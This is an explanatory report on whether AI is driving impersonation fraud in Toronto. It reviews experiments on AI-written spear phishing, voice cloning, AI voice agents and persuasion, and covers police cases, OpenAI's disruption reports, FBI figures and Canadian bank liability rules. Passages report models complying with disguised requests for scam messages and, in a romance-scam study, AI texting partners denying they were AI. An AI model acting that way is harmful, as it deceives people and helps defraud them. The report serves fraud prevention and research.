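Among people with public profiles, about 7% clicked on the general emails written by AI and about 5% on those written by humans. Personalisation therefore multiplied the click rate by about 1.5 to 2. This estimate is rough, because each figure for the general emails is based on only about 100 people.

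Surprisingly, personalised emails in the table did worst with the people the program had the most information about, and hardly better than a general email. Czybik and colleagues found that when the LLM was given a long profile, it paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details, which made the emails vaguer. People with a large public presence may also be more careful with email. If the first explanation is right, a scammer gains more from two or three well-chosen facts than from a long profile, and the Toronto callers who recite a birthday and four card digits are using personal information efficiently.

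The researcher's own emails did better than all the others, with 24 of 99 recipients clicking. The researcher and the software had the same kind of public information, so the difference came from the choice of details and the writing. The AI was faster, taking about 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor, compared with seven minutes for the researcher.

The click rates in the study were probably lower because the university had told its staff that phishing training was coming, and because the researchers used fairly small models that they could run on their own computers. On the other hand, the university's spam filter let all the emails through by arrangement, which raised the rates. The study covers a single university and measures only whether people clicked, not whether they would have gone on to type in a password.

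#### Was AI as good as the experts?

Two years earlier, Heiding and colleagues got a more alarming result when they divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email.

| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

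On these figures AI matched the experts, whereas in the German study it fell far short of a human writer. The main reason is probably that the AI was compared with different kinds of human emails. Heiding's experts wrote one good email about research jobs and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote to each person individually. The German researcher also researched each person individually. Heiding's team also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than those in the German study.

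The high click rates partly reflect how the participants were recruited. They had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and did not know that these would be phishing, so they half expected an invitation about their field. With about 25 people in each group, the study could also have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between AI and the experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), published in a journal in June 2026, reports the same click rates, so it is not newer evidence.

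#### Older adults

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, a group closer than students and academics to the people Toronto's false bank investigators mostly call. The volunteers were recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each received between one and three emails, 268 in total. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link. One of them, a retired physician aged 85, said in an interview that he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

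The study shows that AI can write emails that some older people will click on. It can't show whether these emails work better than the ones criminals already write, because nobody received a human-written email for comparison. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

### Copying a known voice

Voice cloning gets more public attention than profiles do. A cloning program uses a recording of a person to read any text aloud in a similar voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 speakers from two short recordings of each. They tested the clones on 604 listeners in two experiments.

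In the first experiment, 304 people heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody had told them that some of the voices were artificial.

| Pair of clips | Typical share who answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The low figure in the last row matters, because it rules out the possibility that listeners were just answering "same" to everything.

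In the second experiment, 300 other people heard single clips and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People are therefore slightly better than chance when told to listen for a fake, and scammers don't give their targets that warning.

The listeners did not know any of the speakers. A grandmother who has heard her grandson's voice for years might notice a flaw that a stranger would miss. But she might also be frightened, half awake and listening over a poor telephone line, while Barrington's listeners heard clear recordings and had no other task. The experiment does not show which effect is larger. Its clips averaged about five seconds and were produced in advance from written text, so it did not test voice conversion, in which software changes a person's voice as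 they speak.

Listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who suspect a fake voice could keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions. This is a reasonable way to judge a voice, but it is poor advice for avoiding fraud because it gives the caller more time to persuade them.

### Sounding like a bank employee

A scammer posing as a bank investigator does not need a cloned voice, because the customer has never heard the employee he claims to be. Any voice that suits the job will work. This is true even when the scammer uses a real person's name. For example, someone posed as Alison Laurin, the Vancouver deputy police chief, to a victim who was unlikely to know what she sounds like.

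*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that a stranger's voice is artificial. It played 22 Americans 16 scam-call openings of 10 to 15 seconds each. Two men recruited online read half of them, and a commercial speech program produced the other half from the same scripts, using two stock voices. The scripts covered bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize.

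Participants identified 37.5% of the clips correctly. The researchers describe this as worse than guessing, but the comparison is unfair because they counted every "unsure" answer as wrong. Their other measure, of whether participants said "AI" more often for AI clips than for human ones, was about zero, which means the answers contained almost no information about which voices were real.

The most striking errors came with the bank script, where most listeners thought each AI version was a person and at least half thought each human version was AI. Some participants reasoned that banks use automated systems anyway. Others took "um" and "uh" as signs of a human speaker, although the researchers had scripted the same hesitations for both kinds of voice.

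The study used 22 listeners and two voices of each kind, so the exact percentages mean little. Different speakers or another speech program could have given quite different results. The general finding does fit with other work. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared real voices with clones and with AI voices that copy nobody in particular. People sometimes rate AI-generated faces as more human than real ones, and the paper looked for the same effect in voices. As its title indicates, it did not find the effect for clones.

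Training may not help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices. In Bhatti's study, participants who had taken cybersecurity awareness courses still got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong.

### Holding the conversation

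A convincing voice that can only read a script is of limited use. To replace a human caller, software must understand the victim, answer within a second or two and work towards the scammer's goal.

#### Carrying out the steps

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, built a prototype voice agent with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can talk. They connected it to a web browser and gave it five scams to attempt, including a bank transfer and the theft of an email login. It tried each scam five times and succeeded in 9 of the 25 attempts (36%). In the one bank transfer that worked, the agent asked for the username, password and one-time code, then took 26 actions on the bank's real website, in about three minutes.

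A researcher played the victim and believed everything, so the experiment did not test persuasion. Many of the failures came from misheard passwords, and others from complicated web pages. Both problems depend heavily on the quality of the model, so the 36% success rate reflects the models of 2024, and the researchers regarded it as a lower bound for later systems.

#### Getting people to reveal secrets

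*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested the part that Fang and colleagues had left out. The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and take three phone calls. All three callers were AI, though the participants didn't know this, and one tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or her social security number. The researchers gave four groups of 60 increasingly strong warnings beforehand.

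| Instructions to participants | Revealed the secret |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| The same, and the company has already suffered such attacks | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The system used stock voices and often paused for about two seconds before answering. After the calls, the researchers revealed that the callers had been AI, and 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Some may have realised it only in hindsight. But if their answers are accurate, at least 81 people both recognised an AI caller and gave away the secret, although not necessarily in that order or on the same call.

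This suggests that a phone scam can succeed even if the voice doesn't pass for human. Many companies now use automated callers, and a customer who considers automated calls from the bank normal has no reason to hang up on one. A more natural voice seemed to help a little, since people who rated the voice as more realistic were somewhat more likely to have revealed the secret.

The setting makes the percentages hard to apply elsewhere. The secrets were fictitious and nobody stood to lose anything. A secretary's job is to be helpful on the phone, and participants may have thought the researchers wanted them to answer questions. The experiment also had no group with human callers, so it can't show whether AI did better or worse than a human scammer.

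#### Building trust over days

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, compared a human and an LLM as text partners in a study of romance scams, in which the offender spends weeks building a relationship by text before proposing an investment. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners. They believed both were people, but one was an LLM set up to text like a human.

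Participants reported more trust in the LLM than in the human partner, and they complied with its request more often (46% compared with 18%). With so few participants, that gap amounts to about half a dozen people. The LLM's patience, attentiveness and constant availability are advantages in a week of friendly texting, but they would matter less in a bank call that depends on panic.

#### Persuasion outside fraud

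Larger experiments on persuasion support the same conclusion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. In written chats about people's opinions, the canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. A separate test compared the AI and the canvassers at raising real money for charity, and people did donate after chatting with the AI.

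This is evidence about persuasion, and only indirectly about fraud. The donors gave to a charity in a conversation they had agreed to. They had no reason to suspect a trick, and nobody was pressing them to act quickly to protect their savings. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that AI lacks the conversational skill for a scam. Because the conversations were in text, the result doesn't show how well that skill carries over to phone calls, where pauses and interruptions can reveal that the caller is software.

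### Which abilities matter for the Toronto frauds

Coffey's explanation is that callers now know more about their victims, so the experiments on building profiles are the most relevant. They support him on one point, which is that software can quickly assemble a usable profile of a stranger from public sources for almost no money.

These studies don't explain the details that Toronto victims found most convincing. The profiles in them contained jobs, research topics and colleagues, not card digits or recent transactions. The researchers worked only with public information, so they did not test whether an LLM could help a criminal sort and match stolen records.

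None of these experiments compared the same phone call with and without the victim's private details. The German emails come closest, but mentioning someone's card digits might have a stronger effect than mentioning their research interest.

Voice cloning is least useful in the bank and phone company frauds and more useful in the grandparent scam, where the victim knows the voice being imitated. A caller who wants to hide an accent could use a stock AI voice, but the Toronto scams evidently work with human callers using their own voices.

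Conversational AI would mainly change the number of calls. It would also have to sustain longer calls than it did in the experiments. The scam calls in Figueiredo's study averaged less than two minutes, while a scammer posing as a bank investigator may keep a victim on the line for hours.

### What cheaper calls change

If each scam attempt costs *c* and offenders keep *G* from each success, they profit on average when their success rate is above *c* ÷ *G*. Halving the cost of an attempt therefore halves the success rate they need.

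The following example combines prices from the experiments with some simple assumptions:

- The offenders keep US$1,000 from each success, after paying couriers and other helpers.
- A person needs 23.5 minutes to research a victim, the time Heiding and colleagues measured.
- The call lasts 109 seconds, the average for scam calls in Figueiredo's study.
- Human callers earn US$5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used for a low-wage country.
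- AI research costs 3 US cents per person, as in the German study, and an AI call costs 38.5 US cents, as in Figueiredo's.

| Who does the work | Cost per attempt | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| A person researches and calls | US$2.30 | 1 in 430 |
| AI researches, a person calls | US$0.20 | 1 in 5,100 |
| AI researches and calls, at 2024 call prices | US$0.42 | 1 in 2,400 |
| AI researches and calls, at a tenth of that call price | US$0.07 | 1 in 14,600 |

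Almost all the saving comes from using AI for the research. At 2024 prices, replacing the caller as well would have raised the cost, because the AI cost about 21 US cents a minute and the low-wage caller cost 9 cents. Most of the AI's cost was the fee for the synthetic voice. A caller on the average American wage of US$34.55 an hour would cost 58 US cents a minute, so AI would have been cheaper than that even in 2024. The last row shows the effect of a 90% fall in the price of AI calls.

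Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and brings in US$1,000. If a person does everything, 1,000 attempts cost US$2,300, so the scheme loses money. If AI does the research and people make the calls, the attempts cost about US$200, leaving a profit of about US$800. Fraud reports could therefore rise even if callers are no more convincing than before, because it becomes profitable to ring people who will almost certainly hang up.

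The US$1,000 is a guess, but a different amount would change all four success rates in the same proportion, so the comparison between them would stay the same. The example leaves out unanswered calls and the cost of building the software. Heiding and colleagues put that cost at 260 hours of work, or about US$16,000. Spread over 100,000 attempts, it would add 16 US cents to each.

Their own calculation for emails includes that cost. It assumes a gain of US$136 per victim and uses figures from ordinary online marketing for the share of clicks that lead to a payment. An AI phishing system would pay for itself after about 2,900 recipients if that share is 7.9%, or about 54,000 if it is 0.6%. Nobody knows the true share for fraud, so the range is more informative than either number.

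### Safeguards and how they fail

#### Refusals by the AI

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with fraud. Heiding and Lermen tested six leading models of 2025 with 240 requests for messages aimed at older people. Some requests stated their purpose openly and others disguised it. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more categories. Companies update their models often, so these 2025 results may not apply to later versions.

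Better training of AI models can solve only part of the problem. A bank's real fraud alert and a false one may contain the same words, and a model that refused to write either would be useless to the bank. Criminals can also avoid AI companies by running models themselves. Czybik and colleagues ran freely available models on their own hardware, where no provider could see the requests or close an account.

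#### Filters and detectors

Filters that look for suspicious wording have a similar difficulty. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial security system, it flagged one. Gressel and colleagues tried three content filters on romance scam conversations, and the filters caught none of them, presumably because each message was merely friendly. The AI systems they tested also denied being AI when asked.

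LLMs may be better at spotting fraud than older filters. In Heiding's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A detector that wrongly flagged one in ten real emails, which few people would tolerate, would still have had a 15% chance of raising no false alarms in that test.

Another approach is to help the person during the call. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an LLM trained on 571 scam cases to recognise how a fraud typically unfolds and warn the user. In a simulated phone scam, people who had this help became more suspicious than those who did not. Suspicion helps, but some of Figueiredo's participants felt uneasy about the caller and still gave away the information.

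For AI-made voices, Barrington and colleagues discuss watermarks, inaudible signals that a speech program adds to its output so that other software can recognise it. These would work only if every provider used them, since scammers could switch to one that didn't. Watermarks also wouldn't help detect scams like those Coffey describes in Toronto, where a human makes the call and uses AI only for research.

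#### Less public information

Czybik and colleagues recommend that organisations publish fewer personal details that a program can link to an email address. This would make automatic research harder, but their results suggest the benefit may be uneven. People with the most public information clicked least, about half as often as those with only a little, so removing part of a large profile might not protect its owner. Publishing less would also do nothing about details that have already leaked.

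#### Warnings and procedures

Warnings had the clearest effect in any of these experiments, cutting the share of people who revealed a secret from 77% to 33%. That is a substantial benefit for an individual, but it would not necessarily make the scam unprofitable, because 33% is still far above the success rates in the cost example. However, a victim with real savings at stake would surely be harder to persuade than a volunteer with an invented password.

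Of the 116 participants who kept the secret, 62 simply refused. Another 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for the request by email. When they did, the software usually hung up.

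## What is known about AI use in actual frauds

The experiments show what AI can do for a scammer but don't measure how many scammers use it. Police reported AI in only one of six Toronto frauds they have described in some detail since late 2025, a theft from stores that involved no scam calls. No Canadian judgment appears to have established that AI was used in an impersonation call. The best direct evidence comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which examined the accounts of scam groups abroad and found that they used AI mostly to translate and write messages.

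### The Toronto cases

| Fraud | What police say happened | AI in the police account |
|---|---|---|
| Store logins, September 2025 to February 2026 | Suspects recorded employees' passwords and loaded money onto gift cards | "AI-enabled tools" |
| Fake cell tower, from November 2025 | An SMS blaster sent links to false websites | None |
| Card pickup, December 2025 | A false credit investigator sent a courier for a cut-up card | None |
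| Cellphone returns, summer 2026 | Callers had customers mail new phones to them | None |
| False detective and judge, October 2026 | A homeowner paid more than $200,000 | None |
| Remote access, November 2026 | A false phone company employee got into a resident's computer | None |

The offenders may still have used AI in the other five. Police write these notices to find suspects and warn the public, so they have little reason to speculate about software. They also have more to publish when an offender shows up in person. In the card pickup case, CityNews passed on descriptions of a red Morocco soccer jersey and a black BMW X5. A caller abroad using an AI-made profile would leave no such traces, so news coverage probably over-represents simple methods.

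Police also warned that scammers increasingly use couriers and in-person pickups, tactics unrelated to AI, to make schemes like the card scam look legitimate.

#### The false detective and the false judge

Toronto police announced the $200,000 fraud on 27 October 2026, the day before Coffey's television interview. According to CityNews' *Toronto police say woman was targeted in elaborate fraud* (2026), a woman in the city's west end had hired contractors who misled her about the repairs her home needed and charged more than they had quoted. A man calling himself a Toronto police detective then told her the contractors were under investigation for fraud. Another man, who claimed to be a judge, said the court proceedings required her to pay a large sum, which she would get back. She bought several bank drafts and delivered them.

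Police allege that the same group was behind both the repairs and the false officials, and they describe the suspects as having British, Irish or Scottish accents. If police are right, the false detective knew about the contractors because they were his accomplices. Coffey attributes this kind of knowledge, which few strangers could have, to AI, but the false detective would not have needed AI to get it. He also didn't need a synthetic voice or a faked video, because he appeared in person. Police have released his picture and described his height, beard and jacket.

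#### The store logins

In April 2026 police announced charges against seven people over a scheme and said suspects had used "AI-enabled tools, including smart glasses and cellular devices". CP24's *Smart glasses were used to capture login credentials as part of $500K fraud* (2026) reports that the suspects allegedly distracted store employees, captured their logins and passwords, and used them to load money onto gift cards at self-checkout terminals. Police linked 112 incidents to the scheme, and Coffey estimated the losses at about $500,000, or roughly $4,500 per incident.

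Mannie (2026) reports in *7 charged in scheme that used AI tools to defraud Toronto-area stores* that the investigation began in January with a complaint from a national retailer's security department. Officers identified the incidents from surveillance footage, which could show a person in smart glasses near an employee but not what software the glasses were running.

Police did not explain what the AI did. Without any AI, camera glasses can film someone typing a password, and a person can then read it from the video. The suspects may have used AI to read the passwords, but the charges don't depend on it. They are for fraud, holding the proceeds of crime and misuse of a computer system.

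Police have connected this fraud case with AI, but nobody in it is accused of posing as a bank or a phone company, so it adds no evidence about impersonation calls.

### Charges and convictions in Canada

The Canadian case that comes closest to establishing the use of an AI voice is from Lethbridge, Alberta, in 2024. Lethbridge Police Service's *Police charge two men for their part in recent grandparent scams* describes callers who used what sounded like a grandchild's voice, said they were in jail and asked for $9,000 to $10,000 in bail. Police said they "suspect" the scammers used AI. In Global News' *New grandparent scam using AI technology a cause for concern in Alberta* (2024), the sergeant in charge of the force's economic crimes unit was more definite and said scammers copy a voice from a video on Facebook or Instagram. Neither account mentions a recording of the calls or says that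 police found cloning software.

A trial might not have settled how the callers produced the voices. The two accused may never have known. They had answered an online job ad that offered them a share of the cash for picking it up and depositing the rest in an account the scammers controlled. They faced charges of possessing the proceeds of crime, which prosecutors can prove by showing that the men had the money and knew it came from a crime.

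The people who collect the money are generally easier for investigators to find than the callers. Saanich Police's *Quebec Man Convicted of Scam Targeting Seniors* (2025) describes two similar frauds in British Columbia. In each, a caller posed as a relative who needed bail, and a young woman posing as a bail bondsperson came to the door. Information from the victims led detectives to a suspect, and police arrested two people the day after the investigation began.

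#### The Montreal call centres

A much larger case shows how a fraud can come to be labelled as AI. In March 2025, US authorities announced charges against 25 Canadians over a grandparent scam run from call centres in and around Montreal. The scam allegedly took more than US$21 million from older Americans between the summer of 2021 and June 2024, according to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's *25 Canadian nationals connected to nationwide multi-million dollar "grandparent scam"* (2025). The IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since charged seven more people.

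*Incident 973* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, says the group allegedly used AI-cloned voices of grandchildren. The entry lists six news and official reports and quotes their opening lines, which don't mention AI. The dates also make it unlikely that the whole scheme was based on cloning, because cheap and convincing voice cloning was not widely available in 2021. The group could have adopted it later. Canadian police raided the call centres in June 2024 and reportedly caught people in the middle of calls, so the seized evidence may show whether the group did.

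#### Families who recognised the voice

Some reports of cloned voices are based on a family's judgement. In CTV News' *AI suspected in new grandparent scams in Montreal*, Bruno Aiezza described a call in which a supposed grandson asked his mother for $7,000 in bail money. He said the voice pronounced his son's name identically and that "it had to have been AI". The caller also used nicknames his son would use.

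A family's recognition of a voice deserves some weight, since relatives know details of speech that strangers don't. But the nicknames don't indicate how the caller produced the voice. A cloning program can copy the sound of a voice, but the caller would have to learn what a boy calls his grandmother some other way. People also believed callers posing as grandchildren long before cloning existed.

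### What OpenAI found in scammers' accounts

OpenAI can see what people type into ChatGPT, so its investigations provide direct evidence of what scammers ask AI to do. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They mostly asked ChatGPT for help with fairly simple tasks such as translation. They also used it to write messages, produce social media posts and do basic research. OpenAI concluded that they were mainly fitting AI into their existing methods.

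A few scam operations were more ambitious. One wrote detailed biographies for invented investment experts, then pasted its targets' messages into ChatGPT and asked it to reply in character. Another invited people to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen fake investors discussed their trades. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and translated it in one block.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and combined requests typed by hand with an automated chatbot. OpenAI called this combination unusual, which suggests that people were still running the conversations in most of the scams it had seen by February 2026.

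OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes the closest match to the Toronto scams. A group in Cambodia posed as law enforcement agencies and told people they had to pay fines for serious crimes. It used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and to make images of forged passports and legal notices. The group also ran romance, investment and gambling scams. Its messages suggest it may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom supposedly lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses.

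This is good evidence that criminals use AI in impersonation scams. It gives less support to Coffey's explanation that AI assembles a file on each victim before the call, because neither the 2025 report nor the July 2026 report describes a group doing this. The research in the July case was for the scammers' own false identities, such as material for dating profiles. Neither report describes callers posing as bank staff or mentions victims in Canada.

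However, OpenAI would easily miss such a group because it sees only its own service, and a criminal sorting stolen bank records has good reason to run a model on a private computer. The July investigation also started with a lead from WhatsApp, and such leads are more likely to expose groups that send messages than groups that phone.

OpenAI also estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. That ratio doesn't show whether the benefit outweighs the harm, because a scammer can send one AI-written message to thousands of people, while checking a suspicious text usually protects one person.

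### The FBI's count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime, began labelling complaints as "AI related" in 2025. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the label covered 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints, or 2.2%. The labelled complaints accounted for US$893 million of the US$20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%.

| Type of complaint | All complaints | AI-related | Share |
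|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% |

The definition is very broad, counting a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Someone who lost money to a fake company selling AI trading software would presumably count, even if the offenders had used no AI. This may be one reason investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. A victim who never suspected AI would not mention it, so the complaint would normally go uncounted even if the offenders had used AI.

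The FBI argues that the gap between the US$632 million in AI-related investment losses and the total of more than US$8 billion shows that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. But many of the scams may not have used AI, and the count can't distinguish those from scams where the victim didn't recognise it.

Impersonation has a low share in the table, perhaps because scammers who pose as officials use AI less or because their victims have less chance to notice it. A person who has watched a video of a celebrity recommending an investment may later learn that it was fake, but a phone call leaves nothing to examine. The shares may also be somewhat too low, because the FBI's breakdown by type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints.

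Reported losses from voice cloning also look small relative to the attention it receives. Victims reported losing just over US$5 million to "distress" scams, which include the grandparent scam. That is less than 1% of total reported AI-related losses.

If the FBI's 0.8% applied in Toronto, about 23 of the city's roughly 2,800 impersonation reports would mention AI. The number that involved AI could be far higher, since the 0.8% includes only reports in which victims mentioned it.

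The FBI has no comparable figures for 2023 or 2024, so nobody can yet tell from its data whether AI-related fraud is growing. Future increases will also be hard to interpret, because as people hear more about AI scams, more victims will probably mention AI in their complaints, even if offenders don't change their methods. In a TD Bank survey reported by CP24, about three in four Canadians already said advances in AI made them feel more vulnerable to fraud.

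### Why AI use is hard to count

A victim knows what the caller said but not how the caller prepared. Suppose two people each get a call from someone who knows their bank, their address and the last four digits of their card. They would give the police identical statements even if one caller had bought a stolen customer list and the other had used AI to combine the same list with social media profiles.

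Evidence from the offender's side, such as a profile saved on a computer, the history of an AI account, or a confession, could show whether a fraudster used AI. Toronto police have described seizing new phones and SMS blasters, but no AI-made profiles. Neither the Toronto police nor the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre publishes a count of AI cases.

Some scammers also hide their use of AI. OpenAI found Cambodian groups asking ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, apparently because readers associate them with AI writing.

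#### What a voice detector would add

Software that detects synthetic voices could help when a call was recorded, but few victims record their calls. The results would also need careful reading. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 recorded scam calls have a synthetic voice. A detector that catches 90% of the synthetic voices and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones would flag 135 calls, 45 of which have real voices.

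| | Calls | Flagged as synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voices | 100 | 90 |
| Real voices | 900 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

A third of the flagged calls, 45 out of 135, come from real people, because there are nine times as many real voices as synthetic ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 calls were synthetic, the detector would flag about 59, and about 50 of those would be real voices, so a detective who treated a flagged call as synthetic would usually be wrong.

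The total is easier to correct than the individual results. If investigators know the detector's error rates, they can estimate the true share of synthetic voices:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the first example, this is (13.5% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), which gives the correct 10%. The method works only if the error rates hold for real scam calls. Rates measured on clear studio recordings could be badly wrong for calls on a noisy phone line.

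Even a perfect detector would miss cases in which AI gathers the victim's details and a person makes the call.

### How much weight the detective's account deserves

Coffey's unit could well notice a change before it appears in any statistics. Its officers speak to victims directly, so they can compare what callers knew in 2024 with what callers know now. Official figures take much longer to appear. The FBI published its first AI count in April 2026, nearly a year after Coffey says the effect became obvious in Toronto.

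His timing also makes him more credible, because an investigator who just wanted a fashionable explanation could have blamed AI well before mid-2025, when reporters were already asking about it. The police may also have evidence from open investigations that they can't yet release.

In a March 2026 news release, Coffey said that many victims "are not responding to random messages" but to someone who appears to know details of their lives. Victims can describe what a caller knew but can't reliably identify the software used, and the unit has published no other evidence of AI's role.

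The Toronto Police Service overstated its case in citing the loss figures. In the same news release, it wrote that the impact of AI-enabled fraud "is reflected clearly in the data" and cited the increase in losses from confidence scams and related crimes. Those totals include every fraud in each category, whether or not it involved AI.

The unit could test part of Coffey's explanation with records it already has. Officers could take a random sample of impersonation reports from 2024 and 2026 and note which personal details each caller knew. If callers in 2026 knew relatives' names and employers more often, that would fit his account, because AI can find those details online. If the increase were mainly in callers who knew card digits and account details, data breaches would be the more likely cause.

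## Who must stop the fraud and who bears the loss

A customer who sends an e-transfer to someone posing as a bank investigator usually bears the whole loss. Canadian banking law does not require her bank to refund a payment she made herself, and no federal fraud rule makes the phone company that carried the call share the loss. Parliament gave banks new anti-fraud duties in March 2026, but these have not taken effect and do not require banks to repay customers. The federal budget of 5 November 2026 promised stronger rules, which the government has not yet drafted.

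### How the payment method affects who pays

The Department of Finance describes the current rules in Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Financial Consumer Protection Framework Regulations* (2026), which contains draft fraud rules for banks. Credit cards have the strongest protection. Under the Bank Act, the main federal banking law, a customer owes at most $50 when someone else uses the card without permission, and the major card issuers waive even that. Most banks have also signed a voluntary code for debit cards that protects customers from losses beyond their control, including debit card payments they were tricked or intimidated into making. Neither protection applies to e-transfers or wire transfers.

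| How the money left | Main protection | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the credit card | Bank Act limit of $50 | The card issuer |
| A thief used the debit card, or tricked the customer into a debit card payment | Voluntary code | The bank, if the loss was beyond the customer's control |
| A thief got into the account and sent a transfer | None specific to transfers | The bank may hold the customer liable |
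| The customer sent a transfer because of a lie | None specific to transfers | The customer |

These distinctions make little sense from the victim's side. If the same caller tricks two people out of $3,000 each, one through a debit card payment and the other through an e-transfer, only the first can appeal to the debit card code. If a thief breaks into a customer's account, the customer may also lose the money without having made any payment.

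### Authorisation and gross negligence

Even the card protections have an exception for customers who were grossly negligent with their card, account information or passwords. Account agreements typically describe what a bank treats as authorisation or gross negligence, according to the Government of Canada's discussion paper on its fraud strategy. The bank therefore writes many of the terms it later applies to the customer's claim. A bank can easily argue that a customer who gave a fake investigator her PIN, code or card was grossly negligent.

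In July 2025 a caller told Ashley Martins, a student, that her accounts had been compromised and that a courier would collect her cards as evidence. She says she called the number on the back of her debit card and a Scotiabank representative told her to hand over the cards. Within hours, someone spent $14,000 using her cards and a line of credit. Martins says she didn't give away the card for the line of credit or disclose her PIN. Scotiabank held her liable and told her she had "basically" given permission, according to CityNews' *New push to adopt new and stronger Canadian banking laws* (2026).

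If Martins's account is correct, she followed the standard advice to call the bank and still lost the money. A scammer may have kept a landline connection open and answered her call, or a real employee may have made a serious mistake. CityNews did not establish which happened. Scotiabank's phone records should show whether it received the call, but Martins can't search them.

#### Complaints and court cases

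A customer who can't resolve a dispute with the bank can complain to the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments (OBSI). OBSI investigates for free and can recommend compensation, but it has traditionally had no power to order a bank to pay. A customer who made the transfer herself starts with a weak case, because no rule entitles her to a refund. Her case is stronger if she can show that the bank gave her wrong advice, ignored an obvious warning sign or broke its own procedures.

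The Consumers Council of Canada's *Think Consumers* (2026) gave OBSI a B+, the highest overall grade among the federal agencies that the council's experts assessed. The grade covers OBSI's work in general and doesn't show how often deceived customers get money back.

Two rulings described in Western Standard's *Banks to require customer approval for e-transfers under new anti-fraud rules* suggest that banks may owe customers more than the account agreement states. In 2025 a British Columbia tribunal accepted that a bank has a duty to warn customers of potential fraud schemes. But that case concerned $2,000 that a customer sent to the wrong person by mistake, so it did not test the duty in an actual scam.

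The Alberta case is closer to the Toronto frauds. An 81-year-old TD customer withdrew $241,730 in amounts just under $10,000, the threshold for anti-money-laundering reporting, and sent the money to fraudsters. That would have taken at least 25 withdrawals. An associate judge criticised the bank's apparent belief that it owed "no duty of care at all" to ask why. A bank can notice a pattern like this much more easily than a single unusual e-transfer, so the criticism may not help someone who lost everything in one payment.

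### What Bill C-15 requires of banks

Bill C-15, which carried out parts of the 2025 budget, became law on 26 March 2026. Its definition of consumer-targeted fraud includes transactions that a customer authorised because of coercion or deception, so it covers the victims of false bank investigators. Under Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), banks will have to:

- get a customer's consent before turning on certain account features, and let the customer turn them off
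- let customers adjust their own withdrawal and transfer limits, up to the bank's maximum
- notify customers electronically when a feature or limit changes
- follow written policies to detect and prevent fraud and reduce its effects
- train staff who deal with customers
- report on fraud each year to the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada, the regulator that supervises how banks treat customers

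The written policies must include criteria for deciding who counts as a victim and whether that person gets a remedy, but the law doesn't prescribe those criteria. A bank could apparently refuse to refund any transfer that a customer made herself and still comply, as long as it took other steps to reduce the harm.

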